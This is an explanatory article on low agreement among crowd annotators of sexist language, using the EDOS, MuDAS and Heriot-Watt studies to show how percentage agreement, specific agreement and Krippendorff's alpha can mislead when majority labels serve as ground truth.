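# Low agreement among crowd annotators of sexist language and the use of majority labels as ground truth

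## How crowd workers label sexist language, and two experiments that found almost no agreement

Sexism detection is the automatic sorting of text, mostly posts and comments on social media, into sexist and not sexist. Platforms use it to help moderate content, and researchers use it to monitor abuse. The programs learn from a dataset of thousands of texts, each labeled with the right answer. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the people building the dataset ask a few others whether each text is sexist and use the majority answer as the label.

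### How a dataset is made

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes from start to finish how the MuDAS dataset was built. MuDAS holds 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Bazaid and Zubiaga picked 68 videos on subjects that tend to start arguments about gender, such as divorce, harassment and inheritance, and downloaded the 77,603 comments underneath. Each comment was a candidate item, where "item" means one text that needs a label.

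Most of those comments were not sexist, and the share on social media at large is much smaller. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) note in *SemEval-2023 Task 10* that all abusive content together may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of what people post. A random thousand items might include only a handful of sexist ones, too few to train a program, so dataset builders over-sample content that is likely to be sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga ran a language model over all the comments, which flagged 16.8% as sexist, and then over-sampled the flagged comments so that they made up 41.9% of the sample. Kirk and colleagues built an English dataset called EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism) from 20,000 posts on Reddit, a discussion site, and Gab, a network with many far-right users. They selected posts using keyword searches, forums known for hostility to women and the scores of existing toxicity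 classifiers, and 24% of the resulting items were sexist. That prevalence is largely a result of the sampling and does not measure how common sexism is on Reddit.

Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited nine annotators, the people who label the items, with three speakers for each dialect. They gave them a written definition, under which a comment was sexist if it belittled women, discriminated against them, reinforced a stereotype or excused harm that women had suffered. All three speakers of a dialect labelled every comment in it. The annotators came from Prolific, which, like Amazon Mechanical Turk, is an online platform where people do small paid tasks. Annotators from such platforms are called crowd workers, and they usually get little training. In *Resources for Automated Identification of Online Gender-Based Violence*, Abercrombie, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 63 datasets that cover abuse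 of women and found that 16 relied on crowd workers and 19 on academics, from undergraduates to the researchers themselves. Some dataset builders now use language models for most of the labelling. For *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026), two language models labelled the comments and one expert labelled a random hundred as a check.

Dataset creators then combine the votes on each item into a single label. The majority label is the answer that most of the item's annotators gave. The gold label is the one the dataset treats as correct, and it may come from a vote, an expert or both. The gold label is supposed to record the ground truth, meaning the actual fact about the item, but researchers disagree about whether such a fact exists for sexism.

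A majority label is the same whether two of three annotators chose it or all three did. Nobody else can tell the two cases apart unless the dataset's builders publish the individual votes, and the 2023 review by Abercrombie and colleagues found only six datasets that came with them. An item is contested if its annotators were not unanimous. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) count 22% of EDOS as contested, with only three annotators per item.

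Finally, engineers train a model on one part of the dataset and score it on another. EDOS has 14,000 items for training, 2,000 for development and 4,000 for the test. The usual score is macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages the two classes, so the rarer class counts as much as the more common one. The best of the 84 systems on the EDOS leaderboard for the yes/no question reached 0.87. The same kind of label is used for training and scoring, so a flaw in the labels affects both. Models score higher for reproducing the flaw and lower for matching an outvoted annotator's label. Wang and colleagues were still training and testing models on EDOS in August 2026.

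### Sexism, misogyny and hate speech

What annotators look for varies between datasets, and the three most common terms for it overlap. Kirk and colleagues use the broadest term, sexism, for any abuse of women based on their gender, whether open or implied. They distinguish it from misogyny, which they define as expressions of hate towards women. For example, "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" counts as sexist in their dataset, EDOS, because it is a backhanded compliment, though it expresses no hatred. In the Polish dataset, misogyny similarly requires hostility, contempt, hatred or deep prejudice, and generalisations about women without overt hostility go into a separate class for stereotypes.

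*An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) defines misogynistic content as abuse directed at women or a closely related group such as feminists. Its examples include "Girls love your money more than you", which the Polish scheme would presumably classify under stereotypes. "Misogynistic" in one dataset can therefore mean roughly what "sexist" means in another.

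Hate speech covers more targets than sexism does, including race, religion and sexuality, but it typically requires something harsher than a stereotype about women drivers. *MuSeD* (2025), a collection of Spanish videos, follows the common practice of treating misogyny as the subtype of hate speech aimed at women, which leaves a good deal of sexism outside hate speech. This distinction is not consistent across datasets. *DefVerify* (2024) reconstructs the definition behind a widely used set of 16,914 tweets, a fifth of which are labeled "sexist", and under that definition an insult based on negative stereotypes is enough to count as hate speech.

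The philosopher Kate Manne distinguishes sexism, the ideology that justifies a patriarchal order, from misogyny, the conduct that enforces it. Few datasets use this distinction. *Divided by discipline?* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024) reviewed the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found that neither term has an agreed definition and that computational studies often use the two interchangeably. This affects how to interpret any agreement figure, because two annotators who give different answers may have read the text differently or understood the word "sexist" differently. A written definition is supposed to prevent the second kind of difference.

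### Two experiments at Heriot-Watt University

In 2024 a group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh had a new, larger set of annotators label items that already had gold labels. The group's work draws on perspectivism, the view that a dataset should preserve its annotators' differing judgements. The group mainly wanted to learn which people give which answers, and the agreement figures were something of a by-product.

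Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) began with a pilot, reported in *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*. They randomly sampled 400 items from the EDOS test set and recruited 41 Mechanical Turk workers to label them. Like the original annotators, the workers were all based in the United Kingdom. Each had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rating of at least 98%. Up to ten workers labelled each item, using the original EDOS instructions.

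Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, then ran the main study on 1,600 items, 1,200 from EDOS and 400 from the misogyny dataset of Guest and colleagues, known as DOM. Forty-three workers, recruited on the same terms, gave each item up to 23 labels. For their later modelling, Jiang and colleagues report 23,000 labels on 1,000 test items and 6,000 on 600 training items, which works out to about 23 labels per test item and ten per training item. That is about 29,000 labels in total, or around 670 per worker on average, though some workers did far more than others.

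The workers also had a definition of "sexist" to follow. Under the instructions that Jiang and colleagues print, the text must refer to a woman, to women or to supporters of feminism, and it must express negative sentiment against them on the basis of gender. Workers had to judge the text, not its author. The instructions also address some cases likely to cause disagreement. Criticism of feminism as a theory is not sexist, but abuse of feminists as people is, and a gendered slur counts even when it targets nobody in particular.

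Both teams report percentage agreement and Krippendorff's alpha. Percentage agreement is the share of pairs of labels for the same item that match, with no correction for chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected from random labelling.

| | Abercrombie and colleagues, pilot | Jiang and colleagues, main study |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 41 | 43 |
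| Items | 400 | 1,600 |
| Labels per item | up to 10 | up to 23 |
| Alpha among the workers | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Percentage agreement among the workers | 56.7% | not published |
| Alpha, majority label against original label | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Percentage agreement, majority label against original label | 73.2% | 70.8% |
| Positive items, original labels | 108 | 346 |
| Positive items, new majority labels | 127 | 503 |

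An alpha of 0.02 is low even for this field. Guest and colleagues, who used trained annotators, reported 0.49 on the yes/no question about misogyny and conceded that this looks low by the usual standards of language research. In the Heriot-Watt main study, one worker's label for a text was almost no help in predicting another's.

In the pilot, the workers were unanimous on five of 400 items, or 1.25%. The paper gives this as 0.0125%, evidently the right fraction with a percent sign added. (The 0.37 is also called a kappa, a related coefficient, in the text but an alpha in the table.) The workers therefore disagreed on 98.75% of items, while the original annotators disagreed on 22% of EDOS items. The gap is partly due to group size, since ten people are less likely to be unanimous than three. Abercrombie and colleagues also observe that the workers were divided on every item where the new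 majority label differed from the original one. This is weak evidence that division explains the mismatches, because the workers were undivided on only five items. If those five had been scattered at random, all of them would have been among the items with matching labels about one time in five.

The new majority labels were more often positive than the old ones. In the main study, the number of items labeled sexist or misogynistic rose from 346 to 503, with increases from 299 to 406 in the EDOS part and from 47 to 97 in the DOM part. The new labels matched the old ones for 70.8% of items, so about 467 labels changed. For the total to rise by 157, roughly 312 items must have gone from negative to positive and 155 from positive to negative. This means that only about 191 of the 346 originally positive items, a little over half, stayed positive.

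The majority vote also made the workers look more decided than they were. "Not sexist" made up about 57% of the individual labels on the test items, but about 69% of the majority labels on the same items. Both percentages are inferred from the macro F1 that Jiang and colleagues give for a program that always returns the more common answer.

### Which workers said "sexist" more often

Both teams asked the workers to fill in short questionnaires from social psychology. One measures right-wing authoritarianism, meaning attachment to tradition, discipline and strong leaders. Another measures social dominance orientation, the belief that some groups in society should rank above others. The main study added a third, which measures hostile neosexism, meaning resentment of women's demands and of feminism.

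In the pilot, neither authoritarianism nor social dominance correlated significantly with the share of items that a worker called sexist (Spearman correlations of 0.08 and 0.42). White ethnicity was the only demographic variable that did (0.51, p = 0.02), but this was one of five such tests, and the p-values were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The effective sample also seems to have been smaller than 41 people. A correlation of 0.42 would be clearly significant in a sample of that size, but the reported p-value is 0.14, which fits a sample of about 14.

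For the main study, Jiang and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression that predicts each label from the worker's gender and questionnaire scores and gives every worker a personal baseline. The baseline represents the worker's threshold, or how bad a text must seem before he or she calls it sexist. Thresholds can differ greatly. In EXIST, a dataset of English and Spanish tweets, the share of "sexist" answers ranged from 10.5% to 93% across English annotators, according to *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), although different groups read different tweets, which must account for some of the spread.

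Compared with workers who had moderate scores on the same scale, workers high in authoritarianism were more likely to call an item sexist (estimate 2.61), while those high in social dominance (−1.71) or hostile neosexism (−1.54) were less likely to. All three differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.039 for each). Men used the label more than women did (1.16, p = 0.032), but correction raised that p-value to 0.073, and Jiang and colleagues do not count it as a finding.

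They suggest that authoritarianism goes with benevolent sexism, the protective and patronising kind, and that this may explain the readiness to label texts as sexist. Social dominance and neosexism go with hostile sexism, so people who score high may see nothing wrong in texts that match their own beliefs. The neosexism result is plausible, but it may partly reflect how the questionnaire is worded. One statement on it reads "Many women interpret innocent comments and actions as sexist", and a person who agrees with that comes close to saying that they have a high threshold for calling something sexist.

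The authoritarianism result is less reliable. Workers with very high scores did not differ significantly from moderate ones (0.73), and it is odd for an attitude to lose its effect at the top of its scale. Jiang and colleagues flag the inconsistency and mention uneven group sizes as a possible cause. The estimate for high scorers is also very imprecise. If it is in log-odds, as is normal for a yes/no outcome, high authoritarianism multiplies the odds of a "sexist" label by about 14, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 90. Tens of thousands of labels do little to narrow this interval, because the comparison is between people, and there were 42 workers after the removal of one who had labelled a single item. Social dominance had pointed the other way in the pilot, though not significantly.

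Both teams acknowledge most of this. Abercrombie and colleagues warn that their pool was small and may not represent the platform's workers. Jiang and colleagues list the small sample and the unequal number of labels per worker as important limitations, and add that Mechanical Turk workers may give unreliable data about themselves or on sensitive subjects. Their data statement gives some reason for this worry, since 18 of the 43 workers described themselves as bisexual, many times the share in the British population. Either the pool was very unusual or some workers filled in the forms carelessly. If they also labelled carelessly, part of the disagreement is noise unrelated to sexism. Kirk and colleagues tried crowd workers in pilot experiments for EDOS, but switched to trained annotators because their labels were markedly better and more consistent.

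Experts settled disagreements over the original labels in EDOS, and the DOM annotators discussed theirs until they reached a consensus, although both Heriot-Watt papers describe the original labels as simple majority votes. The comparison is therefore between a crowd's vote and a more careful procedure. The 43 crowd annotators agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict (0.02), yet their majority labels matched the original ones on 70.8% of items. The votes may have held a weak common signal that emerged when they were combined, or 70.8% may be less agreement than it sounds.

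## Percentage agreement and why it can look high by chance

Whether 70.8% is high agreement depends on what the figure counts and how high it would be if the annotators had voted without reading the texts. Researchers use "agreement" for at least four different percentages, and the same votes can give a low value for one and a high value for another.

### Four percentages called agreement

For two annotators, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) defines percentage agreement as the number of items on which both chose the same answer, divided by the total number of items. With three or more annotators, some may agree about an item while others do not, so the definition has to be extended. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, mentions three ways to do this: require all annotators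 to agree, require a majority to agree, or average the agreement over all pairs. Requiring a majority does not work for sexism labels, because an odd number of annotators choosing between two answers always produces a majority, so agreement would always be 100%. The usual substitute is to count how often individual annotators side with the majority.

A dataset builder could truthfully report 66%, 77% or 89% agreement for the same votes in MuDAS, the Arabic dataset with three annotators per comment. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that all three gave the same answer on 65.9% of comments. The other 34.1% split two to one, so one of the three pairs of annotators agrees on each of those comments. Pairwise agreement is therefore 65.9% plus a third of 34.1%, or 77.3%. Two of the three annotators match the majority label when the vote splits, so the overall rate of matching it is 65.9% plus two thirds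 of 34.1%, or 88.6%.

The fourth kind of percentage compares two sets of majority labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga showed their annotators 96 comments a second time, and the majority label stayed the same for 95.8% of them. Because the same three people voted both times, this measures their consistency, not whether three other people would have reached the same result. The 70.8% from the main Heriot-Watt study is also of this kind, or nearly so, since experts and group discussion settled many of the original labels. It cannot be compared directly with the 56.7% from the pilot, which is pairwise agreement between individual workers.

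Pairwise agreement also shows how much of the gap in unanimity between the original EDOS annotators (78%) and the pilot's crowd workers (1.25%) comes from group size. It works out at about 85% for the original annotators, against 56.7% for the crowd workers. At 56.7%, groups of three crowd workers would be unanimous on about 35% of items. Lower agreement therefore accounts for the fall from 78% to 35%, and larger groups account for the fall from 35% to 1.25%.

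Unanimity is even harder to interpret when the number of annotators varies within a dataset. *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish misogyny dataset, had two to four experts label each post and reports that all of them agreed about hate speech in 334 of 450 cases, which is 74%, although the text calls it "almost two-thirds". If annotators chose between two labels by flipping coins, two would agree half the time, three a quarter of the time and four an eighth of the time, so there is no single chance rate to compare with the 74%.

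### What coin-flippers would score

The table gives the four percentages for annotators who do not read the texts. In the first two columns, they flip fair coins. In the third, they still answer at random but say "not sexist" three times out of four, which is close to the share of "not sexist" labels in EDOS.

| | Three annotators, fair coins | Five annotators, fair coins | Three annotators, 75% "not sexist" |
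|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pairs | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Unanimity | 25% | 6.25% | 43.75% |
| Annotator against majority | 75% | 68.75% | 81.25% |
| One majority label against another group's | 50% | 50% | 73.6% |

With three annotators, a coin-flipper matches the majority 75% of the time because their own vote counts toward it. Half the time the other two annotators split, so the coin-flipper's vote decides the majority and always matches it. The other half of the time they agree, and the coin-flipper has an even chance of siding with them, which adds 25% to the first 50%. With five annotators, the other four split evenly in 6 of 16 possible ways, or 37.5% of the time, and half of the remaining 62.5% brings the total to 68.75%. The advantage shrinks as the group grows, but with 23 annotators a coin-flipper would still score about 58%. Leaving the annotator's own vote out of the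 majority removes the advantage.

Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, objected to the use of agreement with the majority in a study where seven people marked boundaries in speech. This agreement cannot average less than 50%, because the majority always has at least half the votes. With three annotators the minimum is two thirds, reached when every item splits two to one. Carletta also objected that the method treats the majority as an expert who is always right.

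The limit applies to the average over annotators, and an individual can do worse. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* reports that in the English part of EXIST, where six people labelled each tweet, annotators matched the majority 84.7% of the time on average, but the lowest individual figure was 43.5%. Six people flipping coins would match the majority about 66% of the time on average if a fixed rule assigned tweets with tied votes to one answer, and about 73% if those tweets were left out. The 84.7% average is well above both figures, but the margin is much smaller than 84.7 points.

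### The effect of prevalence

Artstein and Poesio give two reasons why percentage agreement is not comparable across studies. One is that it depends on the number of possible answers. People choosing at random agree half the time when there are two answers and a third of the time when there are three. Merging answers can only raise the figure. The annotators of a Brazilian misogyny dataset chose between "neutral", "toxic" and "misogynistic". *MISO-BR* (Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti, 2026) merged the first two for the yes/no task, so any pair of annotators who had split between "neutral" and "toxic" then counted as agreeing.

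The other reason is prevalence, or how common each answer is. If two annotators answer at random and each gives the more common answer 95% of the time, both will give it on 90.25% of items (0.95 × 0.95) and both will give the rarer answer on 0.25%. They will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Passos and colleagues report that their annotators agreed on 89.5% of pairs, against 50.3% expected by chance. The chance figure was that low because about half of the items were misogynistic. If 1% of the posts in an ordinary stream were sexist, two people guessing at that rate would agree 98% of the time.

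Even within one dataset, a difference in agreement between groups can be partly due to how often each group uses a label. The Egyptian annotators of MuDAS were unanimous on 70.5% of comments and the Saudi annotators on 62.2%. But the Egyptian annotators also used the label "sexist" less often, about 35% of the time compared with 43% for the Saudi annotators. If both groups had labelled at random at those rates, they would have been unanimous on about 32% and 26% of comments respectively.

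The simplest way to exploit prevalence is to give every item the more common label. Always answering "not sexist" would match 50% of the labels in the balanced Brazilian dataset, 58% in MuDAS, 61% in the English test portion of EXIST and 76% in EDOS. These differences come from the sampling and don't measure how hard the texts are to judge. The same problem affects the accuracy of trained models. Guest and colleagues report a misogyny classifier with an accuracy of 93% but an F1 score of only 0.43. The F1 score ignores items correctly left unflagged.

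### The 70.8% match, item by item

The following calculations use totals published by Jiang and colleagues, who do not report these results themselves. Of the 1,600 items in the main study, 1,254 were originally labelled negative, meaning not sexist or not misogynistic. Somebody who labelled every item negative without reading it would therefore have matched 78.4% of the original labels. The crowd majority matched fewer, at 70.8%.

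In the pilot, the crowd majority did almost no better than labelling every item "not sexist". That constant label gives 292 matches out of 400, or 73.0%, and the crowd majority's reported 73.2% corresponds to 293. Abercrombie and colleagues report the constant label's accuracy as 73.18%, which is 292 of 399, so one item may have dropped out of that calculation. They call the crowd majority's match "quite poor", but they base this on a chance-corrected coefficient. The comparison is harder to make in the main study because Jiang and colleagues report the match as a percentage but the constant-label baseline only as a macro F1 of 44.5 out of 100, a measure on which it looks weak.

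A percentage also hides which labels matched. Only one set of whole numbers fits both the published totals and the 70.8%.

| | New majority label positive | New majority label negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label positive | 191 | 155 | 346 |
| Original label negative | 312 | 942 | 1,254 |
| Total | 503 | 1,097 | 1,600 |

Most of the matching labels are negative (942 of 1,133). Only 38% of the 503 items that the crowd majority labeled positive were also positive in the earlier version. Of the 658 items that are positive in at least one version, 29% are positive in both, so someone looking for examples of sexism would find largely different collections in the two versions.

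The crowd labelled 157 more items positive than the original annotators had, so agreement could not have exceeded 90.2%, even if the crowd had kept every original positive. If the crowd had differed only in using a lower threshold, it would have added positives without losing any. But it labelled 155 of the original positives negative, so a lower threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

### Agreement on each answer separately

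One remedy is to report agreement separately for each answer. As Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, recount, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed this in 1990 for medical ratings in which plain agreement was high and chance-corrected agreement low. Positive specific agreement is twice the number of items that both sets call positive, divided by the total number of positive labels in the two sets. Negative specific agreement does the same for negative labels. For the main study:

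- positive: 2 × 191 / (346 + 503) = 45.0%
- negative: 2 × 942 / (1,254 + 1,097) = 80.1%

Plain percentage agreement is the average of these two numbers, weighted by how common each answer is. Across the two sets, 73% of all labels are negative, so the 80.1% gets more weight and the average is 70.8%. In the pilot, the corresponding figures are about 54% for positive labels and 81% for negative ones.

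Vanbelle and colleagues point out that the formula for positive specific agreement is identical to F1, which machine-learning researchers already use. Macro F1 is therefore the plain average of positive and negative specific agreement. If the crowd were scored as a classifier predicting the original labels, its macro F1 would be 0.63. Jiang and colleagues tested Flan-T5, an older language model, without giving it any examples, and it reached 0.61 on the 1,000 test items. The best EDOS system reached 0.87. The workers had only the written instructions, while that system was trained on thousands of labels made by the original annotators and experts, so it could learn their habits as well as their definition.

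Specific agreement also reveals when high percentage agreement comes from labelling everything negative. The next table compares three sets of labels with the original ones. The last row shows the agreement expected if the crowd's 503 positive and 1,097 negative labels were shuffled at random among the items.

| Labels compared with the original ones | Percentage agreement | Positive specific agreement | Negative specific agreement |
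|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority | 70.8% | 45.0% | 80.1% |
| Every item negative | 78.4% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Crowd labels, shuffled | 60.5% | 25.6% | 73.1% |

The crowd majority agrees with the original labels less often than a constant label does, but unlike the constant label, it contains information about them. It scores higher than its own shuffled version on all three measures, and it was positive for 55% of the original positives but only 25% of the original negatives. The lower agreement therefore does not show that the workers were guessing, but the 70.8% agreement is not evidence that they were not, since a constant label scores higher.

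Positive and negative specific agreement also need a baseline, since they reach 25.6% and 73.1% in the shuffled row by chance alone. Papers also need to state clearly which measure they report. *SWSR* (2021), a Chinese sexism dataset labelled by three doctoral students, reports agreement of 71.8% for the sexist class and 96.1% for the non-sexist class, and describes both as Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient. With only two possible labels, kappa has the same value whichever class it is calculated for, so these two different figures are probably percentages of some kind.

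### What percentage agreement is good for

The plain percentage is still useful because it is easy to read and, unlike a chance-corrected coefficient, shows how often labels will differ. In the pilot, replacing one worker's label with another's would have changed the answer about 43% of the time. In the main study, replacing the original labels with the crowd's changes 29% of them. A team deciding whether to relabel a dataset needs numbers like these, as does a platform that removes posts based on one reviewer's judgment. Vanbelle and colleagues accordingly separate agreement, meaning how close two assessments are, from reliability, meaning how well assessments distinguish the cases in a particular population.

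Average agreement over pairs can still mislead if one annotator is unusual. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians judged 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal, and pairs of them agreed on 73% of recordings on average. One obstetrician called 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others ranged from 30% to 45%. Without that obstetrician, average agreement rises to 88%. The Moroccan annotators in MuDAS also labelled at different rates. One called 33.2% of comments sexist and another 55.3%, so those two could not have agreed on more than 77.9% of comments.

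The expected rate of differing labels also applies only to texts like those in the sample. Samples are usually selected to contain more sexist posts than usual, and they may include easy items too. MuDAS still includes 414 comments that Bazaid and Zubiaga chose as clear cases for checking their annotators' work, which raises its unanimity figure by up to two percentage points. A moderation team reviewing ordinary posts would see far fewer sexist comments, and its reviewers might agree much more often because most posts have nothing to do with women.

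## Krippendorff's alpha and why it can be close to zero

The original EDOS annotators agreed on about 85% of pairs and the pilot's crowd workers on 56.7%, but the two groups did not use the label "sexist" equally often, so some of the gap could be due to prevalence. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, designed alpha to take this into account. It compares the disagreement in a dataset with the disagreement that would appear if somebody collected all the labels, shuffled them and dealt them back to the items:

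alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha is negative when annotators disagree more often than shuffled labels would.

### Alpha for ten items, worked by hand

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example with two annotators, Meg and Owen. Its labels, 0 and 1, aren't tied to a topic, so 1 can stand for "sexist" and 0 for "not sexist".

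| Items | Meg's label | Owen's label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 |

Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items, or 60%. Krippendorff calculates alpha from a coincidence table, which counts the pairs of labels within each item. The table counts each item twice, once as Meg-Owen and once as Owen-Meg, because alpha ignores who gave which label. Item 1 therefore adds one 0-1 pair and one 1-0 pair, and item 2 adds two 1-1 pairs.

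| | 0 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs that don't match, 8 of 20, or 0.40. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, differ. The chance of drawing a 0 and then a 1 is 14/20 × 6/19, and the chance of a 1 and then a 0 is the same, so the total is 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095. Shuffled labels would agree 55.8% of the time, so the observed 60% is only slightly better.

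The 19 in that calculation is the small-sample term: a label cannot form a pair with itself, so only 19 remain after the first draw. Using 20 in both places would lower expected disagreement to 0.42 and halve the coefficient to 0.048. The term matters only in tiny datasets. With the roughly 29,000 labels of the main Heriot-Watt study, it raises the coefficient by about 0.00003.

Crowd workers seldom label every item, and alpha accounts for the missing labels by weighting pairs of labels. An item with m labels has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair counts as 1/(m − 1), so the item adds m to the table's total. An item with a single label has no pairs and drops out. In the main study, a test item with 23 labels counted 2.3 times as much as a training item with ten. Suppose a third annotator labels only item 1 and calls it sexist. The item now has the labels 0, 1 and 1, which form six ordered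 pairs that each count as 1/2. Observed disagreement becomes 8/21, expected disagreement becomes 2 × 14 × 7 / (21 × 20), and alpha rises from 0.095 to 0.18. One extra label nearly doubles alpha, so its value on ten items is unreliable.

### Other definitions of chance

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, complain that the literature is full of rival coefficients and put alpha forward as the standard. Most of the rivals share one formula, (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), and differ only in what they expect by chance. For Meg and Owen, they give these values:

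| Coefficient | What counts as chance | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two draws from the pooled labels, without replacement | 55.8% | 0.10 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two draws from the pooled labels, with replacement | 58.0% | 0.05 |
| Cohen's kappa | One draw from each annotator's own labels | 56.0% | 0.09 |
| Randolph's kappa | Every answer equally likely | 50.0% | 0.20 |
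| Gwet's AC1 | Matches produced by an estimated share of guesses | 42.0% | 0.31 |

Fleiss' kappa is practically the same as alpha once there are more than a few dozen labels. Cohen's kappa differs because it calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. Meg said "sexist" for 20% of items and Owen for 40%, and Cohen's kappa counts some of the resulting disagreement as expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio explain when that is desirable with the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. If both say "buy", the advice is more convincing than the same advice from two optimists. But their advice is hard to reproduce, because it depends on which analyst the client asks. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are therefore better for judging whether other annotators would produce the same labels.

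Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible answers, regardless of which labels annotators choose. Artstein and Poesio note a weakness of this approach, which is that adding answers nobody uses raises the coefficient.

The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, he assumes that annotators know the right answer for some items and guess on the rest, and that only guesses can produce chance agreement. Nobody can observe which labels were guesses, so he estimates the share of guesses from how mixed the labels are. If p is the share of "sexist" labels, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. Guesses match half the time, so expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), which is also the expected disagreement in Fleiss' kappa.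 As one label becomes rare, chance agreement therefore approaches 100% for alpha and both of the older kappas but 0% for AC1.

### How high alpha should be

Krippendorff's usual cut-offs are 0.80 for reliable data and 0.667 for data that can support tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio describe how he became stricter over time. In 1980 he offered 0.667 very cautiously, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

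The threshold is far above zero because researchers usually measure agreement on a small sample and then have one person label everything else. If annotators often disagree on the sample, another person would often have labelled the rest of the data differently too. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, adds that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analysing. Agreement that is merely better than chance does not help much with either problem.

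The amount of disagreement an alpha cut-off allows depends on the prevalence of the "sexist" label. If half the labels are "sexist", a cut-off of 0.80 allows pairs of annotators to disagree on 10% of items. If 24% are, as in EDOS, it allows 7.3%, and if 5% are, 1.9%.

The cutoffs are conventions. Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale by Landis and Koch, on which anything above 0.60 is "substantial", and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". They also describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement was a poor guide to whether a program could learn from the labels. Programs coped with very noisy labels as long as the errors had no pattern, but patterned errors caused problems even when the labels were fairly consistent. An alpha below 0.667 therefore does not make a dataset useless for training, though Artstein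 and Poesio reply that somebody still has to show that the program is learning something real. The 0.11 and 0.02 from Heriot-Watt are low on every scale, so it is more useful to ask what made them low.

### Three causes of a low alpha

Alpha may be close to zero because annotators are answering almost at random. Suppose half of a large set of items are sexist, and each of two annotators knows the right answer for a random half of the items and flips a coin for the others. They both know the answer for a quarter of the items, and agree on those. They also agree on half of the remaining three quarters, so they agree on 62.5% of all items and alpha is 0.25. If each knows the answer for only one item in seven, alpha is 0.02.

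Alpha can also be low because one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators label 100 items and agree on 90% of them. If each calls 50 items sexist and they have 45 of these in common, alpha is 0.80. If each calls five items sexist and the two sets don't overlap, they still agree on the 90 items that neither picked, but alpha is −0.05, because randomly shuffling the labels would produce about 90.5% agreement. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, alpha is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. For example, if each annotator calls ten items sexist and they share five, agreement is again 90% and alpha is 0.45.

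The third cause is a difference in thresholds. Suppose two annotators would rank a large set of items from worst to mildest in the same order, but one flags the worst 10% as sexist and the other the worst 60%. They disagree on the half of the items in between. On average they call 35% of items sexist, so if their labels were pooled and shuffled, they would disagree 45.5% of the time, and alpha is −0.10. Cohen's kappa is 0.14, the highest value possible for two annotators with those rates. Neither coefficient shows that the annotators rank the items in the same order.

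### Which cause fits the Heriot-Watt workers

For the pilot, the two published figures are enough to rule out skew as the main cause of the low alpha. Workers disagreed on 43.3% of pairs and alpha was 0.11, so expected disagreement must have been 0.433 / 0.89, or 48.7%, and chance agreement about 51%. Yes/no labels give that result if either 42% or 58% of them are "sexist". The share was almost certainly 42%, because only 32% of the majority labels were positive. That is close to balanced, and perfectly balanced labels with the same 56.7% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.13, so skew lowered alpha by about 0.02.

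If about a quarter of the original EDOS annotators' individual labels were "sexist", as in the final labels, their 85% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.6. Their labels were more skewed than the crowd's, but their alpha was still several times higher.

Jiang and colleagues do not give percentage agreement among the workers in the main study, so chance agreement cannot be calculated in the same way. But about 43% of the labels on the test items were "sexist", and the test items supplied roughly four fifths of all labels, so chance agreement must have been between 50% and 55% whatever the workers answered on the training items. With an alpha of 0.02, actual agreement was between 51% and 56%, so skew does not explain the low alpha here either.

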